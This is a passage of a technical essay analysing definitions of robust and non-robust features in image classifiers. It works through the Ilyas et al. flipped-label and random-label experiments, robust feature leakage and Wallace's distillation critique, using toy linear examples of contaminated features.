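The features add up to the kernel's prediction. The network design and the training data determine them completely, unless two eigenvalues are equal. Tsilivis and Kempe found the leading features fairly consistent across seven designs. For one car image, the fourth feature seemed to capture the dominant colour and the fifth horizontal edges. Features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues later proved this pattern for kernel features in *Robust Feature Inference* (2023).

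With a linear kernel, the formula reduces to Goh's singular vectors, each multiplied by a number. For the contaminated feature x₁ + 3x₂ this works well, since the list contains x₁ and x₂ separately and the mixture never appears. The separation succeeds only because those two coordinates are uncorrelated. Suppose instead that

$$x_1 = 0.6y + 0.8n, \qquad x_2 = 0.5n + 0.866z$$

with a budget of 0.5. Then x₁ is robust, with a usefulness of 0.6 and a robust usefulness of 0.1, and x₂ has a usefulness of zero. But the two share some noise and have equal variance, so the singular vectors are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Their usefulness is 0.36 and 0.55, and their robust usefulness is −0.06 and −0.10. In this case the fixed list consists entirely of mixtures of a robust useful coordinate with a fragile useless one.

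Tsilivis and Kempe also tried keeping only the robust features of the kernel, but in general they could not get non-trivial performance without giving up robustness. This does not contradict the proof above, even though it adds features with positive weights, because they judged both the individual features and their sum by accuracy. Adding features that are robust by that measure does not guarantee a robust sum.

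Singh and colleagues use a similar list for a practical purpose. They want to split a trained model into a robust part and a remainder, and then discard the remainder. They treat the network as a set of last-layer outputs φ(x) with final weights β, take the eigenvectors uᵢ of the matrix E[φφᵀ], and score each one for a given class by

$$s(u_i) = \lambda_i\,(\beta^\top u_i)^2$$

They keep the eigenvectors with the highest scores and report consistent gains in robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet. Applied to x₁ + 3x₂, the method gives x₁ a score of 1.25 and x₂ a score of 0.0225, so keeping only x₁ removes the contamination. But the score measures how much a direction contributes to the model's output, without using the label. The theorem behind it assumes that the label equals the model's output plus random noise, so everything the model computes counts as signal.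 The method would therefore discard a faint direction even if it carried information.

A different approach uses the information bottleneck to sort a network's units by how much noise they tolerate. Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, added random noise to each unit in the last convolutional layer. They adjusted the noise level σₖ for each unit k to keep the prediction correct, while a second loss term pulled σₖ towards the unit's natural variation. A unit counts as robust if σₖ² ends up larger than the greatest natural variance of any unit. The layer's output then splits exactly into a robust part and a non-robust part.

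An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 79.7% on clean images and 44.7% under a PGD attack. The units classed as robust, used alone, scored 99.9% and 99.4%, while the other units scored 34.8% and 20.6%. It is odd for part of a network to do so much better than the whole. Much of the gap probably arises because the procedure adjusts the noise using the correct label, so the choice of units can itself reveal that label. Under PGD, the non-robust units still score above the 10% expected by chance, which suggests that the method finds sensitive units more than units whose correlation with the label an attacker can reverse.

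The noise test also fails to exclude contaminated features, because it disturbs a unit's output, whereas an attacker disturbs the input. Suppose one unit computes x₁ and another computes x₁ + 3x₂. Each output has a mean equal to the label, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 in the first and 0.522 in the second. A test on outputs would therefore give them nearly the same tolerance, even though only the first is robust.

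Some recent definitions require a robust feature to hold still under attack, which is more than keeping its correlation with the label. Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, rate a whole encoder f, the part of the network before the final classifier, by two numbers:

$$\rho = \inf_g \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(f(X)), Y)\big], \qquad \gamma = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{X' \in B_\epsilon(X)} d\big(f(X'), f(X)\big)\Big]$$

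ρ is the lowest loss ℓ that any classifier g can achieve from the output of the encoder f, and γ is the average distance d by which an attacker can move that output. Both should be small. By this measure, x₁ + 3x₂ does worse than x₁, as it should. But with an ordinary distance, γ depends on the scale of f. Multiplying the encoder's output by 0.001 makes γ a thousand times smaller, while ρ stays the same because g can undo this scaling. In the subtraction example, the attacker moves x₂ by at most 0.2 and x₁ + x₂ by as much as 0.283, so x₂ looks steadier even though the attacker can reverse only x₂. The definition also doesn't specify whether the part that moves is predictive. The three researchers assume that the non-robust features attackers use are predictive.

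*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) applies a normalized measure of distortion to pathways through a network as well as to single features. Testing a pathway comes closer to testing a feature's parts. But the measure concerns corruptions such as fog and blur, and it deliberately excludes any effect on predictions, so it can locate a fragile part without showing whether that part is useful.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* changes the definition of usefulness instead. It scores features under four ways of learning from images, including contrastive learning and ordinary supervised learning, and takes the lowest score. On CIFAR-10, robust features score 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307, compared with 0.854 and 0.823 when only supervised learning counts. This is evidence that the usefulness of non-robust features is specific to predicting labels. The new definition does not deal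 with contamination, because a mixture of robust and non-robust features would get its usefulness from the robust part in all four settings.

Theorists can avoid the problem by deciding in advance what the features are. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, give each class one robust and one non-robust vector, all at right angles to one another. Each image is made of patches, and each patch contains one of the two vectors for the image's class, plus random noise. The robust vector is much stronger than the non-robust one but appears in far fewer patches. Every non-robust vector identifies its class, so the list of features cannot include one that is both non-robust and useless. Li and Li prove that, in this model, standard training mainly learns the non-robust vectors, while adversarial training suppresses the learning of those vectors and strengthens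 the learning of the robust ones.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) builds artificial data on the same plan, with a few strong features and a larger number of weak ones, and describes this as an approximation. No one has a list of the strong and weak features in real photographs. Work on real images often keeps the older wording. For example, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (April 2026) refers readers to Ilyas and colleagues for the formal definitions.

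### What a definition must require of the parts

A definition that matches what Ilyas and colleagues meant would have to specify the parts of a feature and require that the parts an attacker can reverse are clearly useful when taken together. Goh's ensemble meets this requirement. The contaminated feature fails it if split into x₁ and 3x₂, but meets it if split, as earlier, into ½x₁ and ½x₁ + 3x₂.

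One might demand that the parts carry separate information, with noise in one part independent of noise in the other. That rules out ½x₁ and ½x₁ + 3x₂, which share the noise in x₁. It does not rule out this split:

$$x_1 + 3x_2 = (0.5x_1 + 6.72x_2) + (0.5x_1 - 3.72x_2)$$

Within each class, the noise in the two brackets is independent. The first bracket has a usefulness of 0.77 and the second 0.85, and an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can reverse either. This split makes the contaminated feature look like an ensemble of two useful, fragile signals. Infinitely many such splits exist, because independent normal noise can be rotated into other independent normal noise. No rule based only on how the parts correlate with the label and with each other can single out the split into x₁ and 3x₂.

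One way to settle the question is to specify how the data arise, as Li and Li do. Another is to use the network's own wiring, though inserting a linear layer can change the wiring without changing the function. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* distinguishes a feature, which belongs to a classifier, from a pattern, which is a set of inputs, such as all images that contain a stop sign. This lets us ask whether what a feature responds to is predictive, but the paper gives no formal test of when a pattern is robust.

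Crawford and colleagues examine what an attack changes instead of splitting the function. If an attack changes real features of the data, they expect a new network trained on the adversarial images, with the target classes as labels, to classify ordinary images better than chance. They also expect the attack to survive the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. At an L∞ budget of 16/255, 95.1% of images from an ordinary PGD attack kept their target class after such changes, compared with 3.9% for attacks built not to fool other networks.

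This approach would usually exclude a contaminated feature, without anyone having to list its parts first. An attack on x₁ + 3x₂ works mainly by moving x₂, and a new network would learn nothing from those movements that helps on ordinary images. But the outcome depends on how the new network learns, particularly on whether it can learn about x₂ without also learning about x₁.

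## The flipped-label experiment and what it rules out

Ilyas and colleagues built two training sets entirely from adversarial images. Each image looks normal to a person but is labeled with the class the attack targeted, so nearly all the labels seem wrong. If attacks changed only meaningless quirks of one network, a new network trained on these images should learn nothing that helps it classify ordinary ones. Engstrom and colleagues also use one of these sets, the flipped-label dataset, to argue that contaminated features can't explain their results.

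### Building the datasets

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50, a widely used design for image recognition, on the ordinary training images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image. For the random-label dataset (D_rand), draw it from all the classes with equal probability. For the flipped-label dataset (D_det), take the next class in a fixed order, so that on CIFAR-10 every cat gets the target "deer", and the last class wraps round to the first.
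3. Run PGD on the image for 100 steps, lowering the network's error for the target class. On CIFAR-10 the L2 budget is 0.5 and each step has length 0.1.
4. Save the changed image with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network on the saved images in the standard way, and test it on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

In both datasets, the attack should make the fragile signals that the first network uses point to the new label. In the random-label dataset, about one image in ten keeps its correct label by chance, which makes the label independent of the original picture, so robust features should be uncorrelated with the label. In the flipped-label dataset, robust features still indicate the original class, which never matches the new label. A network that learned to label anything with a cat's face as a deer would do well in training and then misclassify ordinary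 cats.

With two classes, the flipped label is t = −y. By definition, a robust feature keeps a positive average of y f(x+δ) under every permitted attack, so its average of t f(x+δ) must be negative, whichever network the attack targets. An attacker could reverse any one non-robust feature, but an attack designed to fool one particular network may leave some of them unchanged, so non-robust features aren't guaranteed to agree with t. Ilyas and colleagues therefore say that their procedure only approximates the conditions they want.

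### Results and controls

Ilyas and colleagues report the following accuracy on ordinary test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label dataset | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Flipped-label dataset | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance on CIFAR-10 is 10%, so the new network learned a good deal about ordinary images from both datasets. Restricted ImageNet groups photographs from ImageNet into nine classes, such as dogs, birds and insects. The L2 budget there was 3. Its results are harder to judge because dogs make up 118 of its 203 original ImageNet categories. If each category has the same number of test images, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. But training on the flipped-label dataset wouldn't teach a network to make that guess, since every dog in it is labeled as another class.

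Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in January 2026, also with a ResNet-50. They got 62.0% accuracy from the random-label dataset, close to the original figure, and 33.4% from the flipped-label dataset. The second result is ten points lower than in 2019 but still more than three times chance.

The flipped-label dataset sets the two kinds of evidence against each other. On an ordinary cat, fragile signals learned from this dataset should favour "cat", while robust ones should favour "deer". To see which had more influence, Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks on a relabelled test set, in which they moved every label to the next class. They then rebuilt both datasets by attacking an adversarially trained network instead of a standard one:

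| Network attacked to build the data | Random-label dataset, true test labels | Flipped-label dataset, true test labels | Flipped-label dataset, relabelled test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

With the standard network as the source, the new network predicted the true class 43.7% of the time and the next class 16.2%. The other eight classes shared the remaining 40.1%, or about 5% each. The next class came up about three times as often as the average of those eight, so the original pictures had some influence, but the attack's changes had more.

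Images made by attacking the adversarially trained network gave the opposite result. An attack within the budget seldom changes that network's prediction, so the saved images contain little that predicts their new labels except the robust features of the original class. The new network learned those features and labeled 65.5% of ordinary test images as the next class. This control shows that robust features lead a network to the wrong class when the attack adds no strong competing signal.

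Ilyas and colleagues report accuracy at the end of training. For the data built from the adversarially trained network, accuracy on ordinary images fell as training went on, so stopping earlier would have given higher accuracy. They had no fair way to choose an earlier point, because validation images taken from the altered dataset also have altered labels.

On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs that other researchers had collected to test CIFAR-10 classifiers, the network trained on flipped labels scored 44% and the one trained on random labels scored 55%. Both scores were higher than the networks' CIFAR-10 scores would usually predict, so the results are unlikely to come from tuning on the original test images.

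To test their explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on flipped-label data built from the ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from this data were also fooled more often, when trained normally, by adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. The success of different designs also bears on the worry that the altered images might somehow encode the first network's weights, which the new network then recovers. Engstrom and colleagues argue that a network cannot copy weights into a different design, so what passes from one network to another must be features. They regard this as a restatement of their own hypothesis.

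### Why a contaminated feature should fail

Attacking a contaminated feature mostly changes the part that carries no information about the label. Engstrom and colleagues argue that in the flipped-label dataset, only this useless part would switch to agree with the new label. The robust part would still indicate the original class, so a new network would associate it with the wrong label and fail on ordinary images. Since their networks did well on ordinary images, they conclude that contamination cannot explain the result.

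We can check the argument on the earlier contaminated feature, x₁ + 3x₂, where

$$x_1 = y + 0.5n, \qquad x_2 = 0.05z$$

and the L2 budget is 0.5. The attack moves x₁ by 0.158 and x₂ by 0.474, both away from the true label. Afterwards x₁ averages 0.842y and x₂ averages −0.474y. With the flipped label t = −y, these averages become −0.842t and 0.474t. In the new dataset, the useless coordinate agrees with the label and the useful one disagrees with it.

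Now suppose the new learner fits a linear discriminant. When the noise in the coordinates is independent, the weight on each coordinate is its average for the class t = +1 divided by its noise variance. The weight on x₁ is −0.842/0.25 = −3.37, and the weight on x₂ is 0.474/0.0025 = 190. This classifier makes almost no errors on the attacked data. On clean inputs, its score for the correct label averages −3.37 with a standard deviation of 9.64, so it is right about 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance.

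The classifier fails for a slightly different reason than the one Engstrom and colleagues describe. It does connect x₁ with the wrong label, but it relies mainly on x₂, which is pure noise in clean data. Using x₂ alone would give 50% accuracy, and the small negative weight on x₁ lowers that to 36%. Under either explanation, the classifier does no better than chance.

The same calculation works for any linear classifier and gives a general condition for the experiment to succeed. Suppose the two classes have averages μ and −μ and the same normally distributed noise, with covariance matrix S. The best linear classifier for clean data then has weights w\* = S⁻¹μ. The experimenter attacks some other classifier, whose weight vector scaled to length one is â. Every input with label y moves by −εyâ, so the average of the inputs with flipped label t is t(εâ − μ). A linear discriminant trained on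 these inputs has weights

$$w = S^{-1}(\epsilon\hat a - \mu)$$

On clean data, its average score for the correct label is

$$w\cdot\mu = \epsilon\,\hat a\cdot w^* - \mu\cdot w^*$$

The last term, μ·w\*, is the average score that the best classifier gives the correct label on clean data. The term before it is how much the attack lowers that score. The new classifier therefore beats chance exactly when the attack, although designed for a different classifier, would also push the best classifier's average score below zero.

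For the contaminated feature, the best classifier uses only x₁, with a weight of 4. The attack lowers its average score from 4 to 3.37, which is far too little to reverse it.

The result changes completely if the fragile coordinate carries a faint signal. Replace x₂ with

$$x_3 = 0.1y + 0.05u$$

where u is another independent standard normal, and attack x₁ + 3x₃ with the same budget. The function has the same weights as before and the attack moves the coordinates by the same amounts. But the best classifier for clean data now relies on x₃ as well, and the attack reverses it. A linear discriminant trained on the flipped labels is right on about 93% of clean inputs, even though it gives x₁ a negative weight as before. So the experiment can distinguish two functions that the 2019 definition puts in the same category.

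In this example, the attack also amplifies the faint signal. On clean data x₃ averages 0.1y, but after the attack it averages −0.374y, nearly four times as large and in the opposite direction. The same may happen with real images, because the attack keeps lowering the error for the target class long after the network starts predicting that class. The preference for fragile signals in the CIFAR-10 results, 43.7% against 16.2%, therefore applies to the altered data. A network trained on ordinary images, where those signals are weaker, might not have the same preference.

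### Robust feature leakage

The random-label dataset is much weaker evidence against contamination, even though networks trained on it score higher. When the targets are random, the attack can add a faint robust signal for the new label. Goh (2019) suggested in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the networks might be learning from such signals.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted the concern in their reply and said it was one of the main reasons they had built the flipped-label dataset. Their example is a feature equal to 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with an attack budget of 0.1. With random labels, the feature's correlation with the label is zero before the attack. The attack moves each value by up to 0.1 towards its new label, which raises the correlation to 0.1. If the data contained nothing else, a linear classifier would give this feature a positive weight and classify every ordinary cat and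 dog correctly. With flipped labels, the same attack changes the correlation only from −1 to −0.9, so a classifier that relied on this feature would get ordinary cats and dogs wrong.

Random labels would not clearly expose the contaminated feature x₁ + 3x₂ either. A linear discriminant trained on its random-label dataset classifies about 50.5% of clean inputs correctly, slightly better than chance, because the attack also shifts x₁ a little. A learner trained only on x₁ would be right 97.7% of the time, even though that small shift is all it learned from.

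Goh tested for leakage by restricting the learner to robust features. He trained a robust linear model on CIFAR-10 and took its ten linear features, one for each class. Because the features are linear, he could calculate exactly how much an attacker could change them. Each feature stayed non-negatively correlated with its class under any change to the image of L2 size up to 0.25. For at least 80% of the test images, no change within that limit altered the model's prediction. He then trained linear classifiers on these ten features alone, using the altered datasets, and tested them on ordinary images.

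The classifier scored 23.5% with random labels and 6.81% with flipped labels, compared with 10% for chance. Robust signals had therefore leaked into the random-label dataset, and Goh advised caution in interpreting its results. He found no evidence of leakage in the flipped-label dataset, where the robust features pushed accuracy below chance, as they should if they still indicate the original class. He concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on that dataset.

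Goh gives these scores as 23.5% "out of 88%" and 6.81% "out of 44%". The 44% matches the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues report for flipped labels on CIFAR-10. The appropriate comparison for the 23.5% is 63.3%, their result for random labels on CIFAR-10, which is the dataset Goh used. Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% when they repeated that experiment. The 88% is close to two other results from Ilyas and colleagues, 87.9% for random labels on Restricted ImageNet and 87.68% on CIFAR-10 for a dataset they built by matching a standard network's internal representations.

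The correction makes leakage look more important. Goh's classifier beat chance by 13.5 points, about a quarter of the full network's 53.3-point margin. If the full network had scored 88%, the proportion would have been about a sixth. These proportions are only a rough guide, since a network with access to stronger fragile signals might make little use of the leaked ones. But Goh considered his figure a weak lower bound, because a deep robust network would have features that his ten linear ones miss.

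The control with the adversarially trained network also suggests leakage. Random-label data built by attacking that network gave 25.2% accuracy, and much of what such an attack adds should be robust. With flipped labels, accuracy fell to 5.8%. The two pairs of figures are very similar, although an adversarially trained network can have some non-robust features too.

Goh checked that his features were robust to changes of size 0.25, but the attacks that made the datasets allowed changes of up to 0.5, which could in principle reverse a feature that survives the smaller ones. The 6.81% score suggests that the ten features, taken together, still pointed to the original class. But some of the 23.5% might come from features that are fragile at 0.5, and that part would not strictly be leakage of robust features.

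*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) later examined leakage for universal perturbations, where a single change fools a network on many images. It reports that networks can learn a small signal from these changes. To test whether leaked robust features explain all of this signal, the researchers took ImageNet-M10, a collection drawn from ImageNet, and shifted the labels in a fixed cycle, as in the flipped-label dataset. They found some leakage, but a small part of the signal remained unexplained.

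*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* reports the most recent version of the random-label experiment, which used five sets of small medical images. The researchers used an attack with an L∞ budget of 4/255 to push each correctly classified training image towards a random class, labelled it as that class, and trained a new network of the same design on these images. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that common classes do not dominate. The new networks scored well above chance on all five sets, including 59.24% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where chance is 50%.

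These results extend the finding beyond everyday photographs, but the researchers did not run a flipped-label version, so leaked robust features may account for part of the accuracy. The pneumonia result could be stronger evidence than it seems, because it involves only two classes. If the researchers always chose a target different from the true class, the "random" targets would amount to flipped labels, but they say only that they selected the target randomly.

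The same paper has some indirect evidence against contamination. Adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy on all five sets, for example from 88.55% to 76.08% on the tissue slides. If the fragile features were useless, removing them should not lower accuracy. But adversarial training also changes a network in other ways, so the drop alone doesn't show that the fragile features carried information.

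### All of the features or some of them

If every fragile feature the first network used were contaminated, a network trained on the flipped-label dataset should do no better than chance on ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues got 43.7% accuracy and Crawford and colleagues got 33.4%, where chance is 10%. At least some of what the attack changes must therefore carry information about the class in ordinary images. This rules out the view that all the fragile features are contaminated, provided that a new network can learn the fragile part of a feature separately from the robust part.

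It does not follow that none of the features are contaminated. Suppose the inputs have all three coordinates, and the first network computes

$$x_1 + 3x_2 + 3x_3$$

Here x₂ is pure noise and x₃ carries the faint signal. With a budget of 0.5, the attack spends as much effort on x₂ as on x₃. A linear discriminant trained on the flipped labels is still right on about 76% of clean inputs:

| Function attacked | Fragile part | Accuracy on clean inputs after flipped-label training |
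|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 3x₂ | Noise only | 36% |
| x₁ + 3x₂ + 3x₃ | Noise and signal, equally weighted | 76% |
| x₁ + 3x₃ | Signal only | 93% |

The weight on x₂ can rise to about 7, more than twice the weight on x₃, before accuracy falls to 50%. The experiment can therefore succeed when a network's fragile directions are mostly noise, and it can fail even when one of them carries a signal, as it would here with a weight of 10 on x₂.

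For the same reason, 43.7% does not estimate how much of the network's fragility comes from useful signals. The shortfall from 95.3% could come from contamination, from the misleading robust features, or from fragile signals that the attack did not alter. In their reply to Goh, Engstrom and colleagues claim that the experiments rule out contaminated features. That claim is too broad if it means every such feature, but the experiments do rule out the proposal that contamination explains the whole phenomenon.

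Nor does the experiment rule out fragile features built entirely from robust ones. The function in the last row of the table is a combination of two robust features, with one subtracted from the other:

$$x_1 + 3x_3 = 2(x_1 + x_3) - (x_1 - x_3)$$

Both x₁ + x₃ and x₁ − x₃ are robust at a budget of 0.5. After the attack they average 0.468y and 1.216y, so each still indicates the original class rather than the flipped one, as Ilyas and colleagues predict for robust features. But a learner given only these two features would reach the same 93% accuracy on clean inputs. It would give x₁ + x₃ a weight of about 73 and x₁ − x₃ a weight of about −77, which nearly cancels x₁ and leaves x₃.

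In this case, every feature the learner receives points to the wrong label on its own, but the experiment succeeds because the difference between the features points to the right one. Success on the flipped-label dataset is therefore evidence that some fragile direction carries information about the label. It doesn't show whether the network found that direction as a separate pattern or by subtracting one robust feature from another.

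## When a learner cannot separate the ingredients

Engstrom and colleagues argue that the flipped-label dataset rules out contaminated features. Their argument assumes that the new network can give the useful and useless ingredients different weights. If a network always uses them together, it can learn only how the whole mixture relates to the new label, and the attack has made the whole mixture agree with that label.

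### A learner that has only the mixture

The calculations here reuse the earlier two-coordinate example, in which x₁ follows the label and x₂ is faint noise. The attacker again has an L2 budget of 0.5 and targets the mixture x₁ + 3x₂. These calculations are not from the 2019 exchange.

On clean inputs, the mixture averages y, with a standard deviation of 0.522 within each class. The attack moves it by 0.5 × √10 = 1.581 towards the wrong label, which makes its average −0.581y. Since the flipped label is t = −y, this equals 0.581t. A learner whose only feature is the mixture therefore gives it a positive weight. On clean inputs, this learner predicts the sign of x₁ + 3x₂ and is right about 97% of the time. A linear discriminant trained on the same inputs and labels, but with x₁ and x₂ as separate features, is right 36% of the time.

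The 97% does not depend on whether x₂ is useful. If an attack reverses a feature's average, the feature agrees with the flipped label, and a learner that can use only that feature gives it the correct sign. The learner then does as well on clean inputs as the feature does. So the flipped-label experiment succeeds for such a learner with any feature that the attack reverses, whether or not the feature is contaminated.

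Two statements by Ilyas and colleagues assume different learners. They predict formally that every useful non-robust feature will correlate positively with the new label in the flipped-label dataset, and the mixture, which is such a feature, does. But they also remark, about Goh's example, that networks trained on their datasets would not generalise if the non-robust features were mixtures of this kind. That is true if the learner receives the ingredients, but not if it receives only the mixture.

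Contamination can explain the experiment's success only if both networks form similar mixtures. Suppose the second learner has only x₁ − 3x₂. After the attack on x₁ + 3x₂, this feature averages −2.26t, so the learner gives it a negative weight and classifies only about 3% of clean inputs correctly. If the sign on x₂ were random in each network, accuracy would average 50% across pairs of networks.

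Training also rewards a learner for separating the ingredients if it can. The learner that has only the mixture fits 87% of the attacked training inputs, while the learner with both coordinates fits nearly all of them. Even a poor view of x₂ helps. Suppose a linear discriminant has the mixture and also a separate reading of x₂, blurred by independent noise with standard deviation σ:

| Noise σ in the separate reading of x₂ | Accuracy on clean inputs after flipped-label training |
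|---|---|
| 0 | 36% |
| 0.05 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 93% |
| No separate reading | 97% |

Accuracy passes 50% when σ is about 0.06, slightly more than the natural variation in x₂. Partial separation gives intermediate accuracy, so the assumption behind the exclusion argument can hold to varying degrees.

The length of training matters too. After a single step of gradient descent from zero, a learner with both coordinates has weights in the proportion −0.842 to 0.474. It classifies only 2% of clean inputs correctly, because it has not yet learned how little x₂ varies and relies mainly on x₁. So the same dataset can produce clean accuracy anywhere from 2% to 97%, depending on the learner.

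Real networks may combine ingredients in this way. Zhang and colleagues proved that small ReLU networks mix useless background patterns into useful units, and gradient descent can also average several patterns into one unit. But neither result measures what happens when a network trains on adversarial images.

### Small parts of recognisable patterns

The experiment in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) gives some evidence on whether real networks combine fragile and robust ingredients. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon distinguish three types of predictive pattern:

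- **Recognisable patterns** (Type A), such as a whole dog. Robust features respond to these.
- **Small parts of recognisable patterns** (Type B), such as the texture of a dog's nose. They predict the class but look meaningless alone.
- **Dataset artefacts** (Type C), which predict the class but have no connection to anything a person would recognise.

A non-robust feature might respond to small parts, as the researchers hypothesised, to artefacts, or to both. Their definitions excluded useless patterns, so they were not testing for contamination in Goh's sense. Their experiment is still relevant to that question because it tests whether a network trained on flipped labels has learned anything connected to robust content.

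They tested such networks on rebuilt images. To rebuild a test image, they started from another test image chosen at random and changed it by gradient descent until an adversarially trained network's second-to-last layer gave nearly the same output for it as for the original. Fragile patterns left over from the starting image are unrelated to the rebuilt image's label.

We can imitate this in the two-coordinate example by keeping x₁ and taking the other coordinate from an unrelated input. The table also includes x₃ = 0.1y + 0.05u, the faint coordinate that does carry a signal. In every case, the learner trains on flipped labels:

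| Function attacked | What the learner has | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy when only x₁ is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 3x₂ | Both coordinates | 36% | 36% |
| x₁ + 3x₂ | The mixture only | 97% | 97% |
| x₁ + 3x₃ | Both coordinates | 93% | 47% |
| x₁ + 3x₃ | The mixture only | 99% | 95% |

A learner that separates the coordinates does worse than chance when only x₁ is kept, because it has linked x₁ to the wrong label. A learner that has only the mixture does well, so we would expect accuracy above chance on rebuilt images if networks combine robust and fragile ingredients. But the two learners that have only a mixture score almost the same, so we cannot use the test to determine whether the fragile ingredient is useful.

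The real networks fell between these extremes. On CIFAR-10, the flipped-label network scored 21.9% on ordinary test images and 14.3% on rebuilt ones. On images from nine ImageNet classes, which the researchers shrank to 64 by 64 pixels, the scores were 38.3% and 24.4%. On rebuilt images, the networks thus kept about a third of their margin over chance for CIFAR-10 and about half for the ImageNet classes.

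This is some evidence that flipped-label training teaches networks something connected with robust content. But the CIFAR-10 evidence is weak. Even on ordinary images, the network reached only half the 43.7% accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues reported. The researchers also stopped training when accuracy on a validation set was highest, which could inflate the scores if that set had true labels.

The scores also don't show that networks cannot separate the ingredients. If a dog's nose predicts "dog" and appears in the rebuilt image because the whole dog does, a network could learn the nose alone and still score above chance. In that case, the fragile pattern carries a signal, as Ilyas and colleagues hold. Contamination would also produce above-chance scores, and so would a useful fragile signal that the robust network stores as the difference between two robust features.

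Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon also looked at how much networks have in common, which matters because contamination can explain the flipped-label result only if networks form similar mixtures. A network with standard training scored 58.3% on CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from another network with standard training. It scored 83.7% when the other network had adversarial training at a tiny budget of 1/32, and 69.2% when the budget was 1/2. They concluded that networks share robust features more than non-robust ones.

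The starting images may confound this comparison. A small change to an image is enough to change a standard network's representation, so images rebuilt from that representation stay close to their random starting images. The visible content of those starting images points to unrelated classes, which may partly explain the lower score.

Their attack experiments avoid this problem. With an L2 budget of 2, targeted attacks built on a standard network rarely made other standard networks predict the chosen class. Attacks built on a network adversarially trained with a budget of about 1/16 succeeded far more often. This suggests standard networks share only some of their most fragile features, which makes the flipped-label result harder to explain by matching contamination alone, although some contamination may still be shared.

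### Learning from another network's mistakes

The attack alters each image so that the first network gives it the new label, which means the dataset contains information about that network as well as about images. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, one of the six comments that Distill published, Wallace (2019) argued that this information explains the result. He described the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another from its outputs.

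To show that attacks were unnecessary, he trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, and it scored 63.1% on test images. He then had this network label the 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, leaving the pixels unaltered and using the network's wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set.

He got a stranger result by switching datasets. He trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST with 99.1% accuracy, then had it label pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST as digits, so a dress might be labelled an "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and their digit labels scored 91.04% on real handwritten digits. Rescaling the clothing pictures with the digits' average brightness and spread raised this to 94.5%.

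Wallace's last example used 32 random points in a square, each with a random label from two classes. A small network learned all 32 labels. He then attacked the points with an L∞ budget of 0.12, kept the adversarial points that changed the network's prediction, and trained a second network on them with the wrong labels. The second network got 23 of the original 32 points right. Guessing would do that well about once in a hundred tries.

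Since the labels in this example were random, a point's position could not predict the label of a new point. The second network must have recovered part of the boundary that the first one memorised. But Wallace tested it on the same 32 points, whereas Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on new images. The example shows that adversarial inputs can pass an arbitrary boundary from one network to another, but not that this would help the second network classify images that neither has seen.

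The experiment with unaltered CIFAR-10 images tests on new images, but it differs from the flipped-label experiment in a way that matters for contamination. In the two-coordinate example, the classifier x₁ + 3x₂ gets 2.8% of clean inputs wrong, mostly because x₁ itself is misleading on those inputs. Across these errors, x₁ averages 0.10t, where t is the wrong label, so it agrees slightly with t. A linear discriminant trained only on these errors is right on about 96% of clean inputs, even though it receives x₁ and x₂ separately. After an attack, x₁ averages −0.842t, and the same kind of learner is right only 36% of the time.

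A network can learn from natural mistakes by using a robust feature that happens to match them. This can't explain why a network learns from flipped-label adversarial images, where robust features indicate the original class.

Engstrom and colleagues made a similar point in their reply. A moderately accurate network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass as a frog. A second network trained on such mistakes would learn the same association, which helps it recognize real frogs. They called this "feature distillation" and argued that it also happens in their own experiments.

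Engstrom and colleagues also argued that a large set of inputs labelled by a model does not always reveal the model. A few more labelled points than there are values in each input can be enough to determine a linear classifier. Deep networks can fit far more arbitrary labellings, so the same number of points need not determine them. Engstrom and colleagues cited an earlier failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. They also pointed out that Nakkiran had built adversarial images that fit one network's predictions but taught a second network nothing useful.

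These arguments count against Wallace's broadest claim, that labels from a trained network are enough to explain the result. They do not settle whether the networks can separate the ingredients, because showing that a feature passes from one network to another does not show what the feature is made of. According to the reply, feature distillation would be impossible if attacks did not flip features that are good for classification. In the example where the learner has only x₁ + 3x₂, the attack does flip such a feature, because the mixture predicts the label. The learner then gets 97% of clean inputs right, although the fragile ingredient is useless.

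The results across different designs make quirks of a single network an unlikely explanation. But the five designs that Ilyas and colleagues tested all learned from labelled images, and this similar training may have led them to form similar mixtures. A harder test would change how the second network learns.

### Changing what the learner is trained to do

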